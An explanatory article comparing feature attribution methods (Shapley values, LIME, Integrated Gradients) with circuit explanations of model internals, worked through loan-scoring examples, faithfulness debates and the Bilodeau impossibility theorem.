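# Feature Attribution and Circuit Explanations: What Each Can Tell a Regulator or User

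## Two ways to explain a model's decision

Feature attribution and circuit analysis are two ways to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. A circuit explanation describes the internal parts of the model that computed the output and the connections among them.

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. Someone at the bank could list how each factor changed the score: a missed payment took off 20 points, a modest income took off 10, and five years at the same address added 2. An engineer with access to the model's internals could instead explain that, early in the computation, a group of units combined the missed payment and the modest income into a single signal, something close to "overstretched",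 and later units turned that signal into a low score. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes a similar hypothetical case: a risk assessor that has learned to class an applicant as "foolhardy" because that person once fell for a Ponzi scheme.

Both answers can be true of the same refusal. But nobody could work out the engineer's account from the list, because many different internal computations produce the same 20 points.

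### The parts of a model

Mathematically, a model is a function that takes a list of input features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns an output f(x), here a credit score. An input feature is one item the model receives, such as an income figure, a word in a prompt, or a pixel in a photograph.

The bank's list is easiest to follow on a model small enough to work out by hand, such as a scorecard that gives one point for each £1,000 of income, subtracts 20 for each missed payment in the past year and adds 2 for each year at the current address. The bank lends at 35 points or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000, one missed payment and five years at the address gets 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

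A feature attribution gives each input feature a number, called a feature weight, for one decision. The weights depend on the baseline, usually written x′, which is the reference case the applicant is compared with. If the baseline is a typical applicant with an income of £40,000, no missed payments and four years at the address, the baseline score is 48 and the gap to explain is f(x) − f(x′) = −28. The missed payment accounts for −20 of it, income for −10 and the address for +2. If the baseline is instead a typical refused applicant, with an income of £28,000, one missed payment and three years at the address, the same income gets a weight of +2 and the missed payment gets zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common baselines, including a row of zeros, the population average and cases drawn from the training data.

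A scorecard is simple enough that anyone who has the rule can read the whole computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models, and that on well-organised data with meaningful input features they often predict about as well as complicated ones. The alternative is to train a model that nobody can read, then explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. The boundary between the two approaches is not sharp. Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any. Molnar also notes that the subtraction above, when done against the average of the data, gives Shapley values, one of the standard post-hoc attributions.

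Neural networks are the main example of models that nobody can read. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing many small units called neurons. A neuron typically multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a connection strength set during training, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear rule. The number it produces for a given input is its activation. Engineers also call the connection strengths "weights", but unlike feature weights, which are specific to one decision, they stay the same for every applicant. Most of today's language models use a design called the transformer, which also contains attention heads. These carry information from one position in a text to another, so the model can use a name when it processes a pronoun several words later.

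Neurons, attention heads and whole layers are all components. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Researchers therefore also look for patterns of activity across many neurons. A pattern that seems to stand for a concept is an internal feature. "Overstretched" in the engineer's answer would be an internal feature, while the income figure on the form is an input feature. Much of the literature calls both simply "features".

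A map of a model's computation shows every component or internal feature as a dot, and every route by which one influences another as an arrow. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of that map whose dots and arrows together contribute to some behaviour.

Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many. The bank's list is local. Circuit explanations can be either. Some researchers trace the computation behind a single prompt, and others look for the components that carry out a task across a set of examples.

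### Four meanings of "why?"

The applicant's question could be a request for any of four things.

- Which inputs counted, and how much? Feature attribution sets out to answer this.
- What would have changed the result? The answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what the output would have been had something been different.
- How did the model compute the result? This is the question for a circuit explanation.
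- Will the system behave the same way in other cases? Neither a feature attribution nor a circuit for one decision settles this by itself.

An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. The missed payment has the largest weight on the scorecard, yet the applicant could have had the loan with it still on file, because an income of £45,000 would have brought the score to exactly 35. The two incomes come from an example by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, in which a refused applicant is told that earning £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. They look for the smallest change that produces the desired result, but add that several counterfactuals may serve a person better than the closest one, partly because some facts are easier to change than others. Here a clean payment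 record would also have been enough, at 40 points, but the applicant can no longer make last year's payment on time.

Neither the weights nor the counterfactual describes how the model turns an input into an output. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage of counterfactuals, because a firm can describe how a decision depended on facts outside the model without having to convey the internal state of a system with millions of variables.

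Zednik retells a story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, that illustrates the question about other cases. A network learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs by the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine. It classified all of those photographs correctly, but its method was useless anywhere else. A feature attribution might have exposed the fault by highlighting clouds. But two models can agree on every tested case while one relies on something robust and the other on a shortcut, and Barez and colleagues give this as a reason for examining internals. A description of the mechanism seems a better basis for prediction than a list of weights for one applicant, but someone still has to check that the same mechanism is at work in the next case.

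Writers mean different things by "why". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside. Zednik reserves "why" for the link between a model's behaviour and regularities in the world, such as the association between low income and unpaid loans.

These explanations cover only the model's output, but a decision can also depend on rules outside the model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a lending case in which the bank combines data-driven methods with its own business rules. The scorecard's 35-point threshold is such a rule. Even a perfect explanation of the applicant's 20 points would leave out why the bank set the threshold at 35.

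### Where the two traditions come from

Feature attribution developed largely in computer vision. One early method, from 2014, covered parts of an image with grey squares and recorded how the prediction changed; LIME, Integrated Gradients and methods that use Shapley values followed within a few years. Circuit analysis began partly as a reaction to this work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit work from saliency methods, which highlight influential pixels and had by then drawn much scepticism. The term first appeared in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. Some of those researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, comparing their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Language researchers had been studying the insides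 of networks since at least 2016, and for a time the two communities had little contact. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that feature attribution and circuit analysis use overlapping techniques. Both disturb something and measure the effect, or use gradients or linear approximations, and they differ mainly in whether they score an input feature or a component of the model.

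### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it shows how the model reasoned.

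An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct outputs, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. People's ratings of an explanation don't show that it is faithful either, because people could recognise a faithful explanation on sight only if they already understood the model.

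An explanation's agreement with the model's outputs is also weak evidence that it describes how the model reached them. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. Someone who used the second model to explain the first would conclude that the defendant's race led to the prediction, although the first model never used race.

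Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will depart from the model on some inputs. In practice, it needs to be faithful enough for a given use on a given range of cases. They hold readable models to the same standard, so someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". This is trivial for a three-line scorecard but may not be for a model with hundreds of rules.

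Language models make the problem more pressing because they can produce an explanation on request. When a user asks an assistant for its reasons, it generates more text, which is neither a feature attribution nor a circuit, and the text's fluency is not evidence that it is faithful. Researchers cannot observe the underlying process directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests make different assumptions and can give different results, and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

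### Watching a model and changing it

The strength of an explanation also depends on whether the researcher only observed the model or intervened on it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a chat model that declines harmful requests to illustrate computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder of causation. If a researcher observes that the activations in one layer predict when the model will decline, this shows that the information is present in that layer, but not whether the model uses it. If the researcher intervenes by overwriting those activations and the model declines more often, this shows that they affect its decisions under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is the only mechanism, or that it will hold up against new ways of bypassing the model's safeguards.

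The top step is a counterfactual about one case, such as whether a particular change to the model's activations would have made it decline a prompt it complied with. Joshi and colleagues consider most such claims about internals hard to verify and stress that evidence from a lower step does not support a claim on a higher one.

Counterfactuals about inputs are much easier to check. Anyone who can run the bank's model can enter an income of £45,000 and look at the score. But the result may not hold if the applicant's income really rises. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual with all other variables held constant, whereas a person who starts earning £15,000 more may well have changed jobs and moved house. On the scorecard, a new address loses the applicant 10 points, which brings the total to 25, and the bank refuses again. Feature weights can be misread in a similar way. Sarpong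 and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that users seldom state.

### Who wants to know

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that calling a system interpretable makes little sense without saying to whom. An affected person is the subject of a decision made with a model's help, and wants to understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time. An everyday user of an assistant wants to know whether to rely on its answer. A firm wants to find and repair faults in its model, and its staff want to check that a recommendation is justified before acting on it. An auditor, who may work for a regulator, a court, a certifying body or the firm itself, wants evidence about the whole system, for instance on whether it treats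 a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. A regulator has to decide what evidence to demand from many firms and when to step in.

These interests can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may not want applicants to understand its model too well, in case they game it.

Researchers also disagree about who needs to look inside a model. Zednik thinks applicants and examiners are mostly served by "looking out" at the facts in the world to which the model responds, and assigns "looking inside" mainly to developers. Barez and colleagues give a reason to doubt that looking out is enough for an examiner: tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

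## What a feature weight states and how it is computed

Subtraction was enough to find the feature weights on the bank's scorecard because each input feature adds or removes the same number of points whatever the other features are. In most models, a feature's effect depends on the other features. For example, another bank might refuse anyone who has missed a payment or has high debt. If a refusal scores 1 and an approval scores 0, an applicant with both problems scores 1 and the baseline applicant, who has neither, scores 0. Removing only the missed payment or only the debt leaves the first applicant's score at 1, because the other problem is still enough for a refusal. Changing one feature at a time therefore gives both features a weight of zero, although together they account for the whole difference between the two applicants' scores.

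Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients are widely used ways of assigning weights when features interact like this. All three depend on how the model behaves on inputs other than the applicant's own. Zhang and colleagues treat LIME, Integrated Gradients and a common version of Shapley values as simple approximations to the model around one case that differ in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure error.

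### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order, and a feature's weight is the average change in output from switching that feature.

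The refusal rule has two features, which can be added in two orders. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the debt then adds nothing. If the debt comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the missed payment adds nothing. Each feature's average contribution is therefore 0.5.

For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

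S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are "present". The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, both fractions are one half.

The calculation also depends on what "absent" means. The simplest choice, used in the hand calculation above, is to give every absent feature its baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. If the baseline applicant already has high debt, that applicant scores 1, the score stays at 1 through every step in both orders, and both weights are 0. The bank's rule is the same as before, but there is no difference in score to explain because the bank would have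 refused the baseline applicant too.

Analysts often average the weights over many baselines. If half of the baselines have neither problem and half have only high debt, each weight is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

The name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered every method that explains an output as a starting value plus one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

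- The starting value and the weights add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its weight does not fall.

The proof assumes a definition of "absent". Sundararajan and Najmi found several definitions in use that give very different results, and concluded that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems right as a criticism of how people cite the theorem, which determines a single set of weights once the analyst has chosen v but not which v to choose.

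### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a straight-line model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case as a list of on/off items, such as whether each word is in a text or whether each patch of an image is visible.
2. Make many altered copies by switching some items off, and run the model on each copy.
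3. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Find the linear model g that minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the on/off description of copy z, using no more than a fixed number of items.

The slopes of g are the feature weights. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the words with the highest weights included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

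The refusal rule is small enough to fit by hand because there are only four possible applicants. The last column shows the best straight-line fit when all four count equally.

| Missed payment | High debt | Model's score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.75 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1.25 |

The fit starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for each problem, so the weights are again 0.5 and 0.5. It misses each of the four scores by 0.25, because no straight-line model can reproduce an "or". Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an analyst can measure this kind of error on the altered copies and report it to the user.

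Both slopes shrink if the applicant with neither problem counts for less than the other three. If that applicant has weight w and the others have weight 1, both slopes equal 2w/(1 + 3w), which is 0.5 at w = 1 and about 0.15 at w = 0.1. As w falls to zero, so do both slopes, because the other three applicants all score 1 and a flat line fits them perfectly.

Narrowing LIME's kernel has the same effect. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studies the software's default version for tabular data, in which a copy that differs from the case in k features gets the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. For these four applicants, a width of 1 gives slopes of 0.38 and a width of 0.5 gives slopes of 0.12. An analyst can therefore move the answer most of the way from "each problem counts for half" to "neither matters" by changing a setting that few readers of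 the explanation will see.

The default version for tables also differs from the general recipe in how it handles numbers such as income. It splits each feature's range into four bins and samples new cases across the whole range, one feature at a time. It then records only whether each new value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. The fit is local only because new cases closer to the applicant's are given more weight. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear, the feature weights are proportional to its coefficients, and that features the model doesn't use get zero apart from sampling noise. They also showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls in. A £1 change in income that crosses a bin boundary can therefore alter the explanation substantially, even though a much larger change within a bin has no effect.

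LIME's regression and Shapley's averaging turn out to be closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear fit gives exactly the Shapley values if each on/off pattern with |z| of its d features switched on has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)],

where C(d, |z|) is the number of patterns of that size. This weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces the fit to match the applicant and the baseline exactly. For the refusal rule, the line must pass through 0 for the applicant with no problems and 1 for the applicant with both. The two slopes must then add up to 1, and by symmetry each is 0.5. KernelSHAP is the method that runs this regression on a sample of the patterns.

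### Integrated Gradients

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly as its inputs change, so an analyst can measure its slope, or gradient, with respect to each input. The gradient alone is a poor feature weight because an output can depend heavily on an input and still be flat at the case being explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is level after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1.

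Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline to the actual case. It averages each input's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by how far the input moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For f = xy, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual case of (1, 1), the gradient with respect to x is y. Along the straight line between those points, both inputs equal α, which rises from 0 to 1, so the gradient averages 0.5. Since x moved by 1, its weight is 0.5, and by symmetry y has the same weight. The gradient at the endpoint is 1 for each input, so using endpoint gradients as weights would assign a total of 2 to an output that rose by only 1. With 0/1 inputs, xy is an "and" rule that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, yet its weights are the same as the Shapley weights for the refusal rule's "or", 0.5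 and 0.5.

The weights here also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey rework this example with a baseline of (1, 0). Only y changes along the line, so x gets a weight of 0 and y gets a weight of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a row of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. Sarpong and Commey think a black image is almost always the wrong choice and prefer a blurred or average one. One concern with a black baseline is that a pixel that is already black has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so the formula gives it zero weight even if the network responded to its blackness.

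Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree for the same model, case and baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because that input is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

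The refusal rule as written is unsuitable for Integrated Gradients because its score jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so there is no slope to average. A neural network that implements the rule smoothly would have a slope.

### Completeness and linearity

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share two properties that are often cited in their favour. Completeness means that the weights add up to the difference between the two outputs:

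φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

If the analyst averages over many baselines, f(x′) becomes the average output for those baselines. Shapley values are complete because the steps in each order add up to the total change, so their averages do too. For Integrated Gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided the model is smooth enough along the line. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the condition Sundararajan and colleagues stated was too weak. The corrected version needs extra smoothness assumptions.

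LIME's weights are not complete in general. In the equally weighted fit to the refusal rule, they happened to add up to 1, but with the narrower kernels they added up to 0.76 and 0.24.

Linearity concerns models that are sums of simpler ones. If a bank's score combines two models as a × f₁ + b × f₂, each feature's weight for the combined score must be a times its weight under f₁ plus b times its weight under f₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) cites models that vote together as a case where this is useful. Bilodeau and colleagues define linearity more narrowly. If a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature must get the weight it would have had on its own. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both meet this requirement, which is why they both reproduce the scorecard's −20, −10 and +2. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the default table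 version of LIME is also linear in the first sense when the sample is large and the software does not preselect features.

Completeness guarantees that the weights add up to the right total for the chosen baseline, but many different ways of splitting that total satisfy it equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity together severely restrict what the weights can reveal about nearby cases.

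### What a weight of 0.5 asserts

A missed payment could get a weight of 0.5 from any of these methods, but the number would mean something different each time.

- Under LIME, it means that in the best straight-line approximation to the model around this applicant, the score is 0.5 higher with the missed payment than without it. In the default version for tables, for a numerical feature such as income, the comparison is between the applicant's bin and all the other bins.
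- Under Shapley values with a fixed baseline, it means that switching this feature from the baseline's value to the applicant's raised the score by 0.5 on average, over every order in which the features could have been switched.
- Under Integrated Gradients, it means that as all the features moved together from the baseline to the applicant, this feature's slope accounted for 0.5 of the total rise in the score.

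None of them means that the score would fall by 0.5 if the applicant cleared the missed payment, and under the refusal rule it would not fall at all.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

One way to define an absent feature is to give it the value from a single baseline applicant. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists two other popular ways, which both use data about many applicants. Marginal Shapley values fill in the absent features from other applicants' records, whether or not those values fit the features that are present, so they break the correlations in the data. Conditional Shapley values keep those correlations by filling in only values that are likely given the features that are present.

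The two can disagree about whether a feature matters at all, as a two-feature example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows. In a loan version of that example, the model gives 1 to anyone with a missed payment and 0 to everyone else, and does not use debt. Half of past applicants missed a payment, and 90% of those have high debt, compared with 10% of the rest. The average score is 0.5. The applicant has a missed payment and high debt and scores 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain.

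If the analyst breaks the correlation, the missed payment gets 0.5 and debt gets 0. If the analyst keeps it, each weight is again an average over two orders. With debt first, learning that the applicant has high debt raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, and the missed payment adds the last 0.1. With the missed payment first, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1 and debt adds nothing. The missed payment therefore gets 0.3, and debt gets 0.2 even though the model does not use it.

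Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is wrong, since marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. They think a refused loan applicant needs marginal values, and tested this on records from a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed because their model was linear on the scale they measured, so each marginal value equalled the change from resetting that feature to its average.

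Their second test favoured conditional values. They took real data on 1,000 genes and simulated patients' responses to a drug as the summed activity of 40 of them, plus noise. They then trained a model that uses only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to genes the model did not use. A biologist looking for genes to study would want that, even though it misdescribes the model.

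Researchers disagree most about features deliberately left out of a model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, and conditional values still gave body mass index some weight. They see this as a possible way to detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features. Sundararajan and Najmi found that conditional values gave weight to all seven of the features that a diabetes model ignored, out of ten available. They draw the opposite lesson, warning that an analyst checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. Both interpretations are possible because a conditional value depends on both what the model computes and how well the data predict one feature from others. If a feature had a marginal value of zero but a substantial conditional value, that would at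 least suggest that its information reaches the model through other features.

Breaking correlations means running the model on implausible people, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for thirty years. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, warns that the model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance and that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another.

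Conditional values avoid those cases but require an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is seldom known. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every number in an applicant's record is unique, fixing any one of them leaves only that applicant in the data. Whichever feature is fixed first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same weight regardless of the model. The raw data therefore need some smoothing, but they found no clear rule for how much.

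The name SHAP does not specify whether a value is marginal or conditional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed that features were independent to make the calculation practical. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the marginal version as the most common in practice, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. A report that gives "the SHAP value" of income without naming the version omits part of the value's definition.

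### Access and computation

The methods also differ in what an analyst needs from the model's owner.

| Method | Access needed | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Ability to run the model on chosen inputs | One model run per altered copy, often thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | The same, plus a baseline or comparison data | Up to 2^d feature sets, or about a million for 20 features |
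| KernelSHAP | The same as exact Shapley values | One set of runs per sampled feature set |
| TreeSHAP | The structure of the decision trees | Exact, in time that grows with the number, size and depth of the trees |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, and so usually the network itself | Typically 20 to 300 gradient calculations |

TreeSHAP works only for models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes/no questions. These models are common for tabular data, and TreeSHAP uses their structure to avoid trying every set of features. Integrated Gradients cannot explain them because their outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

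The time needed to explain a prediction depends heavily on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of an image network took around ten minutes.

Sampling adds error to LIME and KernelSHAP, so two runs on the same applicant can give slightly different weights. Integrated Gradients also has an approximation error, because software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues use completeness to check this error, and recommend more steps if the weights do not roughly add up to the difference between the two outputs. They needed between 100 and 1,000 steps for a translation system.

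### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Shapley methods are the best established for tabular models, such as those that score loan applicants. Zhang and colleagues report widespread adoption of KernelSHAP, and Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey lists TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as the preferred methods. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal TreeSHAP as the current default, with the conditional version as a supplement when the correlations between features are themselves meaningful. These recommendations come from research papers, and firms' practice may differ.

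Recent technical work focuses on making conditional Shapley values easier to compute. The *shapr* software provides them in the programming languages R and Python. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* estimates them using large models already trained to make predictions from tables.

For language models that classify text, Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients alongside three methods specific to neural networks. Two of them, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards from the output through the layers. The third, attention rollout, combines the attention patterns of successive layers, but attention shows where a model draws information from, not how much that information affected the output.

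Feature attribution is harder to apply to models that generate text, because it explains a single number and a generated answer is a sequence of words or word pieces. One option is to explain the probability of each piece separately. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation system in 2017 and found that the German "und" was attributed mostly to the English "and". A long answer would produce hundreds of lists of weights, one for each piece, and each list would cover the whole prompt and everything the model had written so far.

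Sarpong and Commey name no preferred method for large language models and call the problem largely open. The same prompt can produce different answers, computing gradients for models with a trillion parameters takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear whether the unit to explain should be a word piece, a phrase or a whole document. A user who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot obtain the gradients that Integrated Gradients requires, and so is limited to methods that delete or replace parts of the prompt and compare the results.

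## What feature weights do not establish

Under the refusal rule, an applicant with a missed payment and high debt gets a weight of 0.5 for each problem, but would still be refused after clearing only one of them.

Now suppose a second, more lenient bank refuses only people who have both problems. This is an "and" rule, and its weights are also 0.5 and 0.5.

| | Weights | Clear one problem | Clear both |
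|---|---|---|---|
| First bank (either problem is enough for a refusal) | 0.5 and 0.5 | Refused | Approved |
| Second bank (refuses only if both are present) | 0.5 and 0.5 | Approved | Approved |

An applicant who received only the weights could not tell which kind of bank had refused the loan, and so could not work out what to do about it. The Shapley calculation is exact for both banks, but it averages over the orders in which the problems can be added. Whichever problem comes first gets all the credit at the first bank, where either is enough for a refusal, and whichever comes last gets it at the second, where both are needed. Averaging therefore gives the two problems equal weights at both banks.

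### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with much richer models. Their theorem assumes features that vary continuously, so the two banks, with their yes/no features, only illustrate it. The theorem has four premises.

- **The method is complete and linear.** Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients qualify, but LIME and plain gradients do not. The proof does not cover conditional Shapley values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.
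- **The user wants to know about nearby cases.** The question is how the output would respond if one feature moved a limited distance up or down while the others stayed fixed. The user has to choose between two possible answers, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income", and may use any rule for choosing, provided that it relies only on the weights.
- **The model could be any of a rich class.** For each of the two answers, the class must include models that behave that way near the applicant and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
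- **Some of the baseline lies outside the range in question.** If the baseline is the training data, one training example outside the range is enough.

The conclusion concerns how often the user's rule gets the answer right. Specificity is how often it recognises the first behaviour when that is the true one, and sensitivity is how often it recognises the second. Both are measured on whichever model the rule handles worst. The theorem states that

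specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the weights and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, and someone who always gives the first answer gets 1 and 0. Either strategy reaches this limit, and no way of reading the weights has a better guarantee.

The proof is easy to follow with a single feature. Suppose the score depends only on income, the applicant earns £30,000 and the baseline applicant earns £40,000. Completeness then leaves no choice about the weight of income, which must be the applicant's score minus the baseline score. Two models could give these scores, with straight lines in between:

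| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £28,000 | 28 | 32 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| £32,000 | 32 | 28 |
| £40,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| **Weight of income** | **−10** | **−10** |

Income has the same weight in both models, even though a £2,000 raise would help the applicant under Model A and hurt them under Model B. The weight can also change while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. If both models gave the baseline applicant 25 points instead of 40, the weight would be +5, but the effect of a £2,000 raise would not change. Including more features doesn't solve this problem if the model adds their contributions separately, because linearity then gives income the same weight.

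A lender could rule out Model B by requiring that the score never falls as income rises. But a third model could stay at 30 points from £28,000 to £32,000 and then climb to 40. Its weight would also be −10, so the applicant still would not know whether earning £2,000 more would change the score.

Feature weights do not, in general, support two common inferences: that raising a feature with a positive weight would raise the output, and that the output is insensitive to a feature with a weight of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second inference in a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival measure.

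The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

### How often the inference fails

A worst-case guarantee is a demanding standard, and models like Model B may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. They took the simple family of models f(x) = axⁿ − x, drew a at random from a bell curve, and computed the weight at x = 1. For a range of baselines, the sign of the weight disagreed with the sign of the model's slope at that point more than a quarter of the time.

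They then tested trained neural networks, ten for each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables (on wine, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three were sets of images. They computed weights for 20 test cases per network with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and ran the network at 20 points along the way.

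A simulated user judged whether raising a feature gave a higher output than lowering it by checking whether the feature's weight exceeded a threshold. To judge whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, the user checked whether the weight's absolute value exceeded a threshold. The experiment used 40 thresholds.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The networks themselves were accurate, averaging 80% on credit approval and 99% on handwritten digits. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, probably because both questions concern small changes and the networks trained on tabular data may be fairly simple. On images, no method clearly beat chance.

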